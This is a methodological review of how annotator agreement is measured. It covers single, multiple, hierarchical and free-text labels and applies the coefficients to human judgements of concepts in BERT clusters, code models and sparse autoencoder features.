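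If the rule for kappa also worked for gamma, agreement between annotators would be at least 0.32 for team 1 and 0.18 for team 2. The rule is only approximate here, because calculating gamma also involves determining which passages correspond to each other. Actual agreement was close to the lower limit for team 1 and well above it for team 2. This is a reason to take the lower limits for the BERT study seriously, but not to treat them as estimates.

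Other projects avoid the problem by calculating agreement before they consolidate. *SciTweets* (2022), which describes a collection of tweets about science, reports Fleiss' kappa for all four annotators' own labels, although the annotators settled three-to-one splits by majority vote and some ties by discussion. Kappa was 0.61 for one category, the same as for Q1 of the BERT study, but it is stronger evidence that people agree. *A Multilingual Dataset of COVID-19 Vaccination Attitudes on Twitter* (2022) reports the same three statistics as the BERT study, but uses them to measure agreement between annotators and treats consolidation as a separate phase.

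*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, reports a kappa of 0.87 for its main group of labels, calculated before a third person settled the disagreements. It also lists 15 free-text fields with a kappa of 1.00, but warns that this value is not an independent estimate of reliability because the text was entered by consensus.

A partial remedy is to compare each annotator with the consolidated answer of the others. *Extracting a Knowledge Base of COVID-19 Events from Social Media* (2020) compared each worker with the majority vote of the other workers and removed those who scored too low. It separately reported a kappa of 0.60 between workers. With only three annotators and yes-or-no answers, leaving the annotator out adds nothing to pairwise agreement. The other two annotators either agree or tie, and if a tie counts as half a match, the result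 is exactly the average agreement between pairs (0.867 for Table A).

Comparing annotators with a single reference answer is legitimate when the reference is produced independently of them. Carletta gives the example of testing whether a simplified labelling scheme produces the same results as a better but more expensive one. In an equivalent test for clusters, specialists would label the clusters without seeing the annotators' answers. The agreement figure would then measure how closely the annotators match the specialists.

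### How reliable is the combined answer?

People who use a data set usually receive only the consolidated labels. These may be more reliable than any one annotator's labels, because combining several answers can cancel out individual mistakes. Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that, for such data sets, researchers who report only the agreement between individuals are measuring the wrong thing. They propose having two separate groups of k raters judge the same items, combining the answers within each group, and calculating an ordinary coefficient such as alpha between the two sets of results.

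Wong and Paritosh tried this on WordSim-353, 353 word pairs that 13 people had rated for similarity on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers who use the set rely only on the mean ratings. Wong and Paritosh repeated the task twice with online workers, collecting 13 ratings per word pair each time. Alpha between the two repetitions was 0.574 when they compared one rating per word pair from each, and 0.940 when they compared the means of the 13 ratings.

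When the combined answer is a mean, a formula from 1910 by Spearman and Brown predicts its reliability without a second group. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the mean of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the original WordSim ratings, r is 0.590 and k is 13, so the formula gives 0.95. It assumes numerical ratings, interchangeable raters, and errors that are independent across raters. The formula could apply to clusters if a data set gave the share of annotators who said yes. For Table A, an alpha of 0.597 would correspond to a reliability of about 0.82 for that share.

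Wong and Paritosh know of no such formula for majority votes. An invented example shows why the kappa between annotators isn't enough to derive one. In each row, half of the answers are yes and three annotators judge every cluster:

| How the annotators answer | Kappa between two annotators | Kappa with their own majority | Kappa between the majorities of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of clusters, with independent mistakes | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
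| Always right on 64% of clusters, coin flip on the other 36% | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Coin flip on every cluster | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

A majority vote removes most mistakes when they are independent slips. But if some clusters are so ambiguous that everyone guesses, the majority answer is also a guess, and a second group will often reach a different one. On average, both situations (the first two rows) produce unanimous answers on 73% of the clusters and two-to-one splits on 27%, so no statistic calculated from a single group of three can distinguish them.

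Wong and Paritosh also use the bootstrap, which simulates a second group by drawing repeatedly from the existing ratings. It gave 0.943 for one of their repetitions, close to the 0.940 from comparing both repetitions. But they note that the method works better with 20 or more ratings per item. With three annotators, redrawing the answers for a unanimous cluster always gives the same answer, even if all three guessed.

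A direct test for the BERT study would therefore need a second team of three to independently judge the same clusters and consolidate its answers using the same procedure. To save money, the team could judge only a random subset of the clusters.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both kinds of reliability, because agreement between individuals describes the labelling process and k-rater reliability describes the resulting data. In the BERT study, the claim that people can recognise a concept in a cluster depends on agreement between individuals. Dalvi and colleagues also used the labelled clusters to train a classifier, which assigned concept labels to nearly a million more words, and the quality of that data set depends on the consolidated answers. Their published table does not directly measure either kind of reliability.

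## How is agreement measured when a cluster carries several labels?

Researchers can treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and combine the results, or define a distance between whole sets of labels and use it in Krippendorff's alpha. With one common distance, the two methods give almost the same number.

The BERT study by Dalvi and colleagues used neither. It reports agreement on whether a cluster is meaningful and on whether two clusters combine, but not on the concept labels. If one annotator called a cluster meaningful because its words were German and another because they all began with a capital letter, this counts as full agreement in the published figures.

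The study's final labels show how easily label sets can differ. Three of its clusters appear to contain German surnames, and all three have the labels for last name, proper noun and title case. One also has SEM:origin:europe:germany, another has that label plus SEM:named_entity:person, and the third has SEM:origin:europe:germany_related. The clusters themselves may differ in these ways, but two annotators labeling the same cluster could also have disagreed like this.

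Before choosing a formula, an analyst has to decide how to treat annotators who answered no to Q1 and so named no concept. If their response counts as an empty set of labels, label agreement partly repeats agreement on Q1. If it counts as missing, label agreement covers only clusters that at least two annotators found meaningful. This separates label agreement from agreement on Q1 but leaves out some of the doubtful clusters.

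Michelli, Tong and Shutova (2024), in *A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use*, made a similar choice. Two annotators could give each metaphor up to three of nine intentions, such as humour or persuasion. The reported alpha of 0.77 covers the 301 of 360 items for which both annotators gave at least one intention. In the full data set, 827 of 988 metaphors had only one intention, so the figure probably reflects agreement on single labels more than agreement on sets.

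### Comparing two sets of labels

Suppose one annotator labels a cluster {title case, Germany} and another labels it {Germany}. Three common measures give very different values for this pair.

Jaccard similarity is the number of labels the two sets share, divided by the number of labels that appear in either. Here it is 1/2.

MASI, which Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2006, multiplies the Jaccard similarity by a factor that is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap without either containing the other, and 0 if they share nothing. {Germany} and {title case, Germany} have a Jaccard similarity of 1/2, and the second set contains the first, so MASI is 1/2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

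Hamming agreement is the fraction of labels in the whole inventory on which the annotators made the same decision, whether they both assigned the label or both left it out. The annotators differ on only one of the 174 labels, title case, so their Hamming agreement is 173/174 = 0.994.

The table compares {title case, Germany} with five possible answers from a second annotator:

| Second annotator | Jaccard | MASI | Hamming, 174 labels |
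|---|---|---|---|
| {title case, Germany} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {Germany} | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.994 |
| {Germany, proper noun} | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.989 |
| no labels | 0 | 0 | 0.989 |
| {weather} | 0 | 0 | 0.983 |

Hamming agreement is 0.983 even when the second annotator saw something unrelated, because both annotators left out the same 171 labels. If annotators give at most three labels each, two sets can differ on at most six labels, so Hamming agreement can't fall below 168/174, or 0.966.

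It can be informative when two annotators both leave out a label. Menzner and Leidner give the example of engineers inspecting an aircraft with a checklist of possible defects. Nearly all boxes should stay empty, and two engineers who leave the same box empty have both checked that part. Menzner and Leidner contrast this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may argue about which of the two it shows, but they agree it isn't any other animal, so adding more animals to the list raises Hamming agreement without making the answers more reliable.

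The BERT annotators were closer to the second situation, because their instructions did not require them to consider every label for every cluster. Two annotators who both left out "weather" for a cluster of surnames had probably never thought about it.

Subtracting any of the three measures from 1 gives a distance that alpha can use. In 2016, Krippendorff and Richard Craggs also published a version of alpha for multi-valued data, in which an annotator's answer can be a set of values.

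With Hamming distance, the size of the inventory cancels out of alpha, because it divides both the observed and the expected disagreement:

α = 1 − (average number of labels on which two sets for the same cluster differ) / (average number on which two sets drawn from all the answers differ)

If two annotators' label sets for the same cluster differ on one label on average, and randomly paired sets differ on five, alpha is 0.8 whether the inventory has 20 labels or 174. Chance correction therefore removes most of the effect of labels that both annotators left out.

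### One coefficient per label

The other approach turns each label into a yes-or-no question, such as "did the annotator assign title case to this cluster?", and calculates Fleiss' kappa for each. This shows which labels have low agreement, but averaging the kappas over many labels can be misleading.

Many labels are rare. If three annotators judge 279 clusters and a label appears on only one cluster, kappa for that label is about 0 if one annotator assigned it, about 0.5 if two did, and 1 if all three did. An average over many such labels mostly reflects a few individual decisions.

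Labels that nobody used are a bigger problem, because their kappa is 0/0, which is undefined. If the software returns 1 when every answer is the same, as NLTK's alpha function does, each unused label in the inventory adds a score of 1 to the average.

Menzner and Leidner avoid both problems by averaging observed agreement and chance agreement over all labels first, and only then applying the formula for kappa. They show that the result is a weighted average of the kappas for the individual labels. Let P_o(j), P_e(j) and κ(j) be the observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa for label j. The number of labels cancels, so the pooled coefficient is

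κ_pooled = Σ [P_o(j) − P_e(j)] / Σ [1 − P_e(j)]

By the definition of kappa, P_o(j) − P_e(j) equals [1 − P_e(j)] × κ(j). Writing w(j) for 1 − P_e(j) gives

κ_pooled = Σ w(j) κ(j) / Σ w(j)

If annotators assigned label j in a share p of their decisions, its weight is w(j) = 2p(1 − p). The weight is largest for a label that annotators assign half the time and zero for one they always or never assign, so unused labels don't affect the result.

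The tables from the earlier sections show how much the weights can matter. Suppose the annotators' decisions follow Table B for "title case" and Table C for "Germany", with yes and no swapped in Table C so that they rarely assign "Germany". Observed agreement is 0.867 for both labels.

| Label | Share of decisions that assign it | Kappa | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title case | 0.50 | 0.733 | 0.500 |
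| Germany | 0.07 | −0.071 | 0.124 |

The plain average of the two kappas is 0.33, but the pooled coefficient is 0.57. A reader who sees only the pooled figure wouldn't know that the annotators never agreed on when to assign "Germany".

The BERT study would have the same problem on a larger scale. More than 50 of the final label sets in its appendix include title case, but only one includes SEM:animal:sea_animal. Based on these counts, title case would have about 40 times the weight of sea animals. A pooled coefficient would largely measure whether people notice capital letters, although the study is mainly about finer distinctions of meaning.

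The pooled coefficient also almost equals alpha with Hamming distance. On complete data, they differ only by the small correction that separates alpha from Fleiss' kappa when each annotator gives a single answer. For three annotators and 279 clusters, the gap would be at most 0.0012 unless agreement was below chance.

Hamming distance treats each label separately, so it ignores which labels tend to occur together, a limitation that Menzner and Leidner acknowledge. In the BERT labels, nearly every last name is also a proper noun, and two annotators who disagree about whether the words are names may differ on three or four labels at once.

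### An example with 31 labels

Menzner and Leidner illustrate their method with real annotations of four sentences from news articles. Three annotators could assign any of 31 types of bias to each sentence. They assigned a type in 28 of the 372 yes-or-no decisions and never used 20 of the 31 types.

All three annotators chose the same label for the first sentence. For the second, annotator 1 chose political bias and projection bias. The other two chose unsubstantiated claims and word choice, and one of them added speculation. Annotator 1 shared no labels with the others, but Hamming agreement for this sentence is still 0.89.

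The results depend heavily on the coefficient and the inventory:

| Inventory | Observed agreement | Pooled coefficient | Gwet's AC1 | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 labels | 0.914 | 0.232 | 0.903 | 0.828 |
| The 11 labels used | 0.758 | 0.232 | 0.646 | 0.515 |

Removing the unused labels leaves the pooled coefficient unchanged, because their weight is zero, but lowers AC1 from 0.903 to 0.646. AC1 weights labels the opposite way, because its chance term is low when one answer dominates. Each unused label has a perfect score and gets the largest possible weight, 1. In the 31-label version, the 20 unused labels have 73% of the total weight (calculated from the published figures).

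The effect has no natural limit. If the same annotators had made the same assignments from an inventory of 174 labels, AC1 would be 0.984, but the pooled coefficient would still be 0.232.

Menzner and Leidner also calculate the lowest value each coefficient could have reached if the annotators had used each label just as often but agreed as little as possible. With all 31 labels, the minimum is −0.34 for the pooled coefficient and 0.83 for AC1, so the AC1 of 0.903 is close to the lowest value possible on these data.

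Neither inventory is always right. Menzner and Leidner think the full list is appropriate if all annotators really considered every label on it. They warn that removing labels afterwards changes what the coefficient measures and can hide that the list was too long.

Kappa for each label is more informative than any of the totals. It is 1 for faulty analogy, which all three annotators assigned only to the first sentence. For political bias it is −0.125, because annotator 1 assigned that label to three of the four sentences, annotator 2 to one and annotator 3 to none. They probably had different ideas of what counts as political. Four sentences are too few to be sure, but the same pattern in a full study would show which definition to rewrite.

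A plain average can also be misleading. In the example, the mean alpha over the 11 used labels is 0.26, but if software returns 1 for each of the 20 unused labels, the mean over all 31 rises to 0.74.

### One set of answers, four distances

Menzner and Leidner print every annotator's labels, so alpha can be calculated with other distances. The table also includes an invented example with two annotators. They always agree on each cluster's semantic label, which is different for every cluster, but each flips a coin to decide whether to add "title case". All the alphas were calculated for this report, and those for the invented example assume a large number of clusters.

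| Distance | News example: raw agreement | News example: alpha | Invented example: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set must match | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| MASI | 0.331 | 0.272 | 0.66 |
| Jaccard | 0.409 | 0.326 | 0.73 |
| Hamming | 0.914 | 0.296 | 0.80 |

In the news example, raw agreement ranges from 0.25 to 0.91, but the four alphas lie within about 0.11 of each other. Chance correction removes most of the difference because a distance that raises agreement between annotators also raises agreement between randomly paired label sets.

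In the invented example, the values still differ after chance correction. The annotators agree perfectly on meaning and not at all on capital letters, and each distance weights the two differently. Artstein and Poesio warn that several distances between sets are defensible and that they give different alphas for the same annotations, which makes the values hard to interpret. Here the two separate results, a kappa of 1 for each semantic label and 0 for title case, are much clearer than any combined value.

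Menzner and Leidner's program seems to calculate something other than the usual MASI similarity. They report a MASI of 0.509 for the news example, but the usual definition gives 0.331 for the label sets they print. In their simulation, average MASI was 0.547 when annotators assigned half of the labels at random. That is also too high, because the usual MASI can't be higher than Jaccard similarity, which averages about a third for such sets.

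### Random picks, resampling and pairs of labels

Some researchers have designed coefficients specifically for multiple labels. Menzner and Leidner compare three of them with their own.

Andrew Rosenberg and Ed Binkowski proposed an augmented kappa in 2004 for annotators who give several labels because they aren't sure which one is right. According to Menzner and Leidner, it amounts to picking one of each annotator's labels at random and calculating kappa on the picks. If both annotators write {title case, Germany}, the picks match half of the time, and if both write the same four labels, they match a quarter of the time. This makes sense if only one label can be true, since an annotator who lists four candidates has narrowed down the answer less than one who lists two. But all four labels can be true of a cluster of German surnames, and the coefficient would penalise annotators for describing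 it fully.

Marian Marchal and colleagues (2022) compare only the labels that annotators selected, so unused labels don't inflate the result. They estimate chance agreement by repeatedly resampling the annotations (bootstrapping) instead of using a formula. Menzner and Leidner object that this simulated estimate is harder to interpret. They also point out that the method can't give annotators credit for agreeing that a label doesn't apply, which would matter for the aircraft checklist.

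The coefficient A_m, which Plaban Bhowmick and colleagues introduced in 2008, measures agreement on pairs of labels. For each pair, it compares whether annotators assigned both labels, neither or just one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of labels, so 174 labels produce 15,051 pairs. A_m also gives only one value for the whole data set, so it doesn't show which labels are unclear.

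On the news example, augmented kappa is 0.253, A_m is 0.281, and the bootstrapped coefficient is 0.366.

To see how the coefficients behave when the true situation is known, Menzner and Leidner simulated annotations with 3, 5 or 10 annotators, 20, 50 or 100 items, and 5, 10 or 25 labels. Each label applied to an item with a probability of 20%, 50% or 80%. The annotators either copied the true labels, copied them but got each decision wrong 10% of the time, or ignored them and assigned labels at random at the same overall rate. Each value below is an average of 540 runs:

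| Annotators | Labels that apply | Pooled | AC1 | Fixed baseline | Bootstrapped | A_m | Augmented kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.381 |
| Perfect | 50% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.171 |
| Perfect | 80% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.042 |
| 10% errors | 20% | 0.523 | 0.710 | 0.640 | 0.487 | 0.424 | 0.164 |
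| 10% errors | 50% | 0.634 | 0.647 | 0.641 | 0.619 | 0.495 | 0.101 |
| 10% errors | 80% | 0.524 | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.030 |
| Random | 20% | −0.007 | 0.529 | 0.359 | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Random | 50% | −0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 80% | −0.004 | 0.532 | 0.362 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Augmented kappa is only 0.042 for annotators who agree perfectly when 80% of the labels apply. If both annotators give an item the same 20 of 25 possible labels, random picks from their two sets match 5% of the time, compared with 4% for two random picks from all 25 labels, so perfect agreement scores barely above chance.

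As with single yes-or-no answers, AC1 and the fixed baseline are well above zero when annotators choose at random and labels are rare or very common. The effect is stronger for concept labels, which each apply to far fewer than 20% of clusters. If annotators assigned each label at random to 1% of the clusters, AC1 would be about 0.98.

The simulation leaves out two features of concept labels. Within each scenario, all labels were equally common, so the weights in the pooled coefficient were nearly equal and the simulation couldn't show the effect of weighting. The labels were also independent of each other, unlike labels such as "last names" and "proper nouns". Menzner and Leidner say the simulation illustrates how the models behave, and don't claim it shows that one coefficient is more valid than the others.

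### Labels that form a hierarchy

All the distances described so far treat SEM:origin:europe and SEM:origin:europe:germany as completely different labels, even though two annotators who chose them would agree that the words share a European origin and differ only on how specific the label should be. Menzner and Leidner say that their own method is often insufficient for hierarchical labels and recommend alpha with a distance designed for the task.

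In *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022) describe two general ways to build such a distance. They didn't test either on sets of concept labels, but both are easy to adapt.

One is to break a complex answer into simple parts. A hierarchical label can be replaced by all the levels on its path, so that SEM:origin:europe:germany becomes {SEM, SEM:origin, SEM:origin:europe, SEM:origin:europe:germany}. Jaccard similarity between these longer sets then gives partial credit:

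| Compared with SEM:origin:europe:germany | Shared levels | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SEM:origin:europe | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| SEM:origin:europe:france | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |
| SEM:origin:asia:arab | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| SEM:weather | 1 of 5 | 0.20 |

This also solves a smaller problem in the BERT labels. One German surname cluster is labeled both "person" and "person: last name", while another is labeled only "person: last name". Once every label includes its path, the two sets of labels count as the same answer.

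Partial credit can be misleading if the label hierarchy is inconsistent. The BERT inventory contains both SEM:origin:french and SEM:origin:europe:france. These labels share two of their five distinct levels, so their similarity is 0.40, less than the 0.60 between France and Germany. If two annotators both recognised French words but each chose a different one of these labels, they would seem to disagree more than two who named different countries.

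The other way is to start with a distance between single labels and extend it to sets. For each label in set A, find the closest label in set B and average these smallest distances. Then do the same from B to A, and take the mean of the two averages. With the path distance from the table, {title case, Germany} and {Europe} are compared as follows:

- From the first set, title case is at distance 1 from Europe and Germany is at distance 0.25, for an average of 0.625.
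- From the second set, Europe is at distance 0.25 from its closest match, Germany.
- The distance between the sets is (0.625 + 0.25)/2 = 0.44.

For the original pair, {title case, Germany} and {Germany}, the distance is 0.25. The similarity is therefore 0.75, compared with 0.5 for Jaccard.

Braylan and colleagues assume that distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third answer is never shorter than the direct distance. They don't examine whether this assumption is necessary, and their own set distance can violate it. Suppose one annotator writes {title case}, another writes {Germany}, and the consolidators keep both labels. Each annotator is at distance 0.25 from the final answer, but the annotators are at distance 1 from each other. The earlier result that annotators disagree with each other at most twice as much as with the consolidated answer relies on the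 triangle inequality, so it fails here, where the ratio is four. With Jaccard distance, the ratio is two.

A simpler option, which needs no new distance, is to cut all labels off at the same level and calculate agreement separately for each level. At the level below SEM, the BERT labels have 42 categories, such as sport and geopolitics. High agreement at that level and low agreement on the full labels would mean that annotators recognise the general topic but differ on the details.

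### An inventory that grows during annotation

A list of labels that grows as annotators work, as in the BERT study, can create agreement even when they guess.

Suppose a study has two equally long rounds, and a label is available only in the second. Nobody assigns it in the first round, so agreement on it is 100%. In the second round, each annotator assigns it to a random 40% of the clusters, so any two annotators agree on 52% of the clusters by chance (0.4² + 0.6²). Overall agreement is therefore 76%. Across both rounds, annotators assign the label in 20% of their decisions, which gives a chance agreement of 0.68 (0.2² + 0.8²). Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25, although every decision in the second round was random. Calculating agreement separately for each round removes this error and gives a kappa of 0 for the second round.

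The list may also affect what annotators write. A person who sees SEM:fashion:apparel on the list is likely to choose it for a cluster of clothing words, even if they would have called it "textiles" or "shopping" on their own. Having new annotators name some clusters without the list would help show how much of the agreement comes from the list.

The labels in a growing list are also hard to count. The final label sets in the BERT paper's appendix contain at least ten labels that aren't in its tables of concept labels, such as LEX:case:upper_case and LEX:prefix:un. An analyst calculating AC1 or raw Hamming agreement would have to guess how many labels annotators could have assigned. Jaccard, MASI and the pooled coefficient don't depend on that number.

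### Names in free text

When annotators invent names, they may use different words for the same idea. The BERT inventory includes SEM:fashion:apparel and SEM:fashion:clothes, as well as SEM:origin:portuguese and SEM:origin:europe:portugal. If two annotators had given the same cluster the two names in either pair, any measure that requires names to match exactly would count this as a disagreement, even though they differed only in wording.

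One solution is to merge synonyms before calculating agreement. It is safer to give the person merging them only an alphabetical list of names, without the clusters or the annotators. If that person can see where annotators disagreed, they may merge more readily in those cases, which raises agreement.

Another solution is to measure the distance between texts. Braylan and colleagues compared four such distances on about 2,500 crowdsourced English translations of 250 Japanese sentences. Levenshtein distance counts how many words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one translation into the other. BLEU and GLEU compare short sequences of words, and BERTScore compares the words' vectors in BERT, so it can score synonyms as similar.

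| Distance | Alpha | KS | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.276 | 0.774 | 0.537 |
| BLEU | 0.182 | 0.853 | 0.579 |
| GLEU | 0.166 | 0.876 | 0.810 |
| BERTScore | 0.453 | 0.909 | 0.895 |

The translations are the same in every row, but alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45. Alpha is also higher for Levenshtein distance than for BLEU and GLEU, which earlier researchers considered better measures of translation.

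BERTScore would be a poor choice for the BERT study, however well it handles synonyms. The annotators were supposed to judge independently whether BERT's groupings make sense to people, but BERTScore would use BERT's representations to determine how similar the names two annotators gave a cluster are. A distance based on a dictionary or on human ratings of similarity would avoid this circularity.

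### Choosing a distance

Braylan and colleagues argue that alpha can't show which distance function is best, because it compares only the average observed distance with the average expected by chance. In their invented example, two data sets have the same averages and therefore the same alpha, 0.33. In one, the distances vary so widely that many observed distances are no smaller than those expected by chance. In the other, the observed and expected distances hardly overlap.

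They propose two alternatives that use all the distances. Both compare the distances between answers to the same item with the distances between answers to different items.

- KS, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For every possible distance x, it takes the share of same-item pairs at distance x or less, subtracts the same share for different-item pairs, and keeps the largest result.
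- σ is the share of same-item pairs that are closer than chance would plausibly make them, meaning that fewer than 5% of different-item pairs are as close.

They recommend choosing the distance with the highest KS and reporting σ for that distance. They describe the reported KS value as 1 minus the test's p-value. With thousands of pairs, that would nearly always be almost exactly 1, so the values in their results are presumably the gaps themselves.

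The news example from Menzner and Leidner shows how this works for label sets. Its 12 label sets form 12 same-sentence pairs and 54 different-sentence pairs. The values below are calculated here and leave out a smoothing step that Braylan and colleagues use for σ:

| Distance | Alpha | KS | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole set must match | 0.214 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hamming | 0.296 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| MASI | 0.272 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
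| Jaccard | 0.326 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Hamming and Jaccard have similar alphas, but Jaccard separates the two kinds of pairs much better. Two annotators who each give one unrelated label differ on only two labels, so Hamming distance places them closer than two annotators who each give four or five labels and share two. Jaccard places the first pair at the maximum distance. Twelve label sets are too few for a general conclusion, but Hamming distance has this problem whenever the number of labels per cluster varies, as it does in the BERT study.

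Braylan and colleagues found a similar pattern in most of their seven tasks, which included drawing boxes around objects and marking names in a text. Distances that gave partial credit usually separated the pairs better than all-or-nothing ones. They judged KS by whether it ranked the distances as earlier research suggested it should, so the result supports KS only to the extent that those expectations are right.

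KS and σ are designed for tasks with many possible answers and can fail when there are few. In Table A, 68% of randomly paired yes-or-no answers match, so no match between annotators can count as unusually close. As a result, σ is 0 even though the annotators agree on 87% of the pairs.

Choosing the distance that best separates the clusters can also hide disagreement that matters. In the invented example where annotators flip a coin for title case, a distance that ignores title case would separate the clusters perfectly. That is the right choice if capital letters don't matter to the study. But if the study claims that people can recognise spelling patterns in BERT's clusters, this distance would hide the annotators' failure to do so.

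## What have studies of model concepts reported?

Recent studies report kappas from 0.53 to 0.86 for judgements about model concepts, but these figures aren't comparable across studies because participants answered different questions. Some judged whether a cluster helped explain a prediction, some guessed what a model had predicted, and some rated explanations written by a language model. None of the coefficients below measures whether two people give the same cluster the same name.

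### Whether a cluster helps to explain a prediction

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* studied a model that had learned to recognise the programming language of a piece of code. For each piece, the team estimated which token had contributed most to the prediction and found that token's cluster. Three researchers saw the code, the token, the prediction, a word cloud of the cluster and a language model's explanation of the cluster. They answered two yes-or-no questions: does the token alone indicate the language, and does the cluster help with the prediction?

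| Question | "Yes" | Fleiss' kappa | Observed agreement | Agreement on "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the token enough? | 24.3% | 0.577 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Does the cluster help? | 48.6% | 0.525 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The study doesn't report the last two columns, but they can be calculated from the kappas if the percentages are shares of all three annotators' answers. Kappa and observed agreement are both higher for the first question, but agreement on "yes" is lower. The annotators often agreed that a token was not enough, but agreed less often on which tokens were enough.

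The study also doesn't report how many token-cluster pairs the annotators judged. All three read the same machine-written explanation before answering the second question, so some of their agreement may come from the explanation rather than the cluster.

Its main result is that clusters helped in a further 37.0% of cases, where the token alone was not enough. The wording in the appendix is different and could mean 37.0% of the cases with an insufficient token, which would be only 28% of all cases. The annotators settled disagreements by discussion, so the kappas measure agreement between their answers before the final decisions.

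### Guessing a model's prediction from a word cloud

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* reports the highest kappa, 0.864. It compares a new method for finding concepts with a clustering baseline. Fourteen annotators looked at word clouds for 19 sentences from film reviews. Each cloud contained the words that a method had grouped with the sentence's most important token. Without seeing the sentence, the annotators guessed whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. The kappa measures their agreement on these guesses.

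| | Clustering | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.59 | 0.864 |
| Guesses that matched the model's prediction | 54.14% | 78.20% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | 5.98 | 8.44 |

The percentages correspond to 144 and 208 matches out of 266, so all 14 people apparently judged all 19 clouds from each method.

The annotators did not have to name a concept. If one saw words about boredom and another saw words about bad acting, both would guess "negative" and count as agreeing.

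Annotators also agreed on wrong guesses. With two possible answers, chance agreement is at least 0.5, so a kappa of 0.864 means that at most 6.8% of the 1,729 pairs, or 117 pairs, disagreed. Each annotator who differs from the majority in a group of 14 creates at least seven disagreeing pairs, so at most 16 guesses went against the majority for their cloud. Since 58 guesses failed to match the model, at least 42 of them were majority guesses, spread over at least three clouds. If all 14 annotators had guessed wrong on four clouds and right on the rest, the match rate would be 78.9%, close to the published figure.

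For the clustering baseline, at least 79% of pairs agreed, but the guesses matched the model's predictions barely more often than chance, possibly because the clouds showed the review's true sentiment. The team had chosen roughly equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, so someone who always recognised the true sentiment would match the model only about half the time.

The match rate is therefore better evidence for the new method than its kappa is. It is weaker support for the study's claim that annotators recover the model's prediction even when the prediction is wrong. The study gives no separate match rate for wrong predictions, and annotators who matched every correct prediction would need to match only about 56% of the wrong ones to reach the overall rate of 78%.

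### Rating features of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label these features much as they label clusters, by reading the text that activates them.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a language-model agent to explain which inputs activate a feature, which words become more likely when researchers amplify it, and how those inputs and words are connected. In their introductory example, a feature responds to words about cats and makes words such as "cute" more likely.

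Two researchers with experience of sparse autoencoders independently assessed 40 features without seeing the system's scores. For each feature, they rated the plausibility of the connection from 1 to 5 and labelled it "Equivalent" (both ends express the same concept), "Shift" (the ends express different but related concepts) or "Break" (the evidence establishes no connection).

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
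|---|---|---|
| Relation label | 70.0% | 0.576 |
| Plausibility, 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (quadratic weights) |
| Plausibility of at least 4 | 92.5% | 0.826 |

The 0.841 isn't comparable with the other two kappas because it uses quadratic weights. A difference of one point counts as 1 and a difference of four points as 16, so near misses lower kappa only slightly. The annotators also rated how well the explanations of the input and the output fitted, but the study doesn't report their agreement on those ratings.

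The two annotators disagreed in a surprisingly regular way, which the coefficient of 0.576 doesn't show. That coefficient implies a chance agreement of 0.29. With three labels, chance agreement can't be below 0.33 if it is calculated from both annotators' pooled label proportions, so the two must have used the labels in different proportions. They disagreed on 12 of the 40 features. Trying all possible counts shows that the published figures are possible only if one annotator chose the same label in all 12 cases and the other chose the same alternative in 11 of them.

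This suggests that the two researchers drew one boundary in different places, rather than making scattered mistakes. Fleiss' kappa, which counts such a difference as full disagreement, would be about 0.55.

The difference could affect one of Liu and colleagues' main findings, that 70.7% of 215 features have different concepts at the two ends (63.7% Shift and 7.0% Break). They classified these features with the help of a language model and reviewed the results themselves. In the sample of 40, one annotator used one of the labels 12 more times than the other did, a difference of 30 percentage points. Liu and colleagues don't report which labels the annotators disagreed on, but if the disputed boundary lies between Equivalent and Shift, the 70.7% depends heavily on whose reading the classification follows.

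### Why a correlation is not agreement

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it can be high even when the scores differ. Suppose one annotator uses the ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and a second annotator always rates the same features one point higher. Their ratings never match, but the correlation is 1. Kappa with quadratic weights is 0.71, and ordinary kappa is −0.23.

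Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, report a correlation between people on an intruder test, which uses no labels. A person sees five short texts with some words highlighted. Four of the texts activate the same feature, and the person has to find the one that doesn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 56 features of a small language model and averaged 65% accuracy. Their accuracy was 78% for texts that activated the feature most strongly. It was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Applying kappa's formula to the average accuracy gives (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.56.

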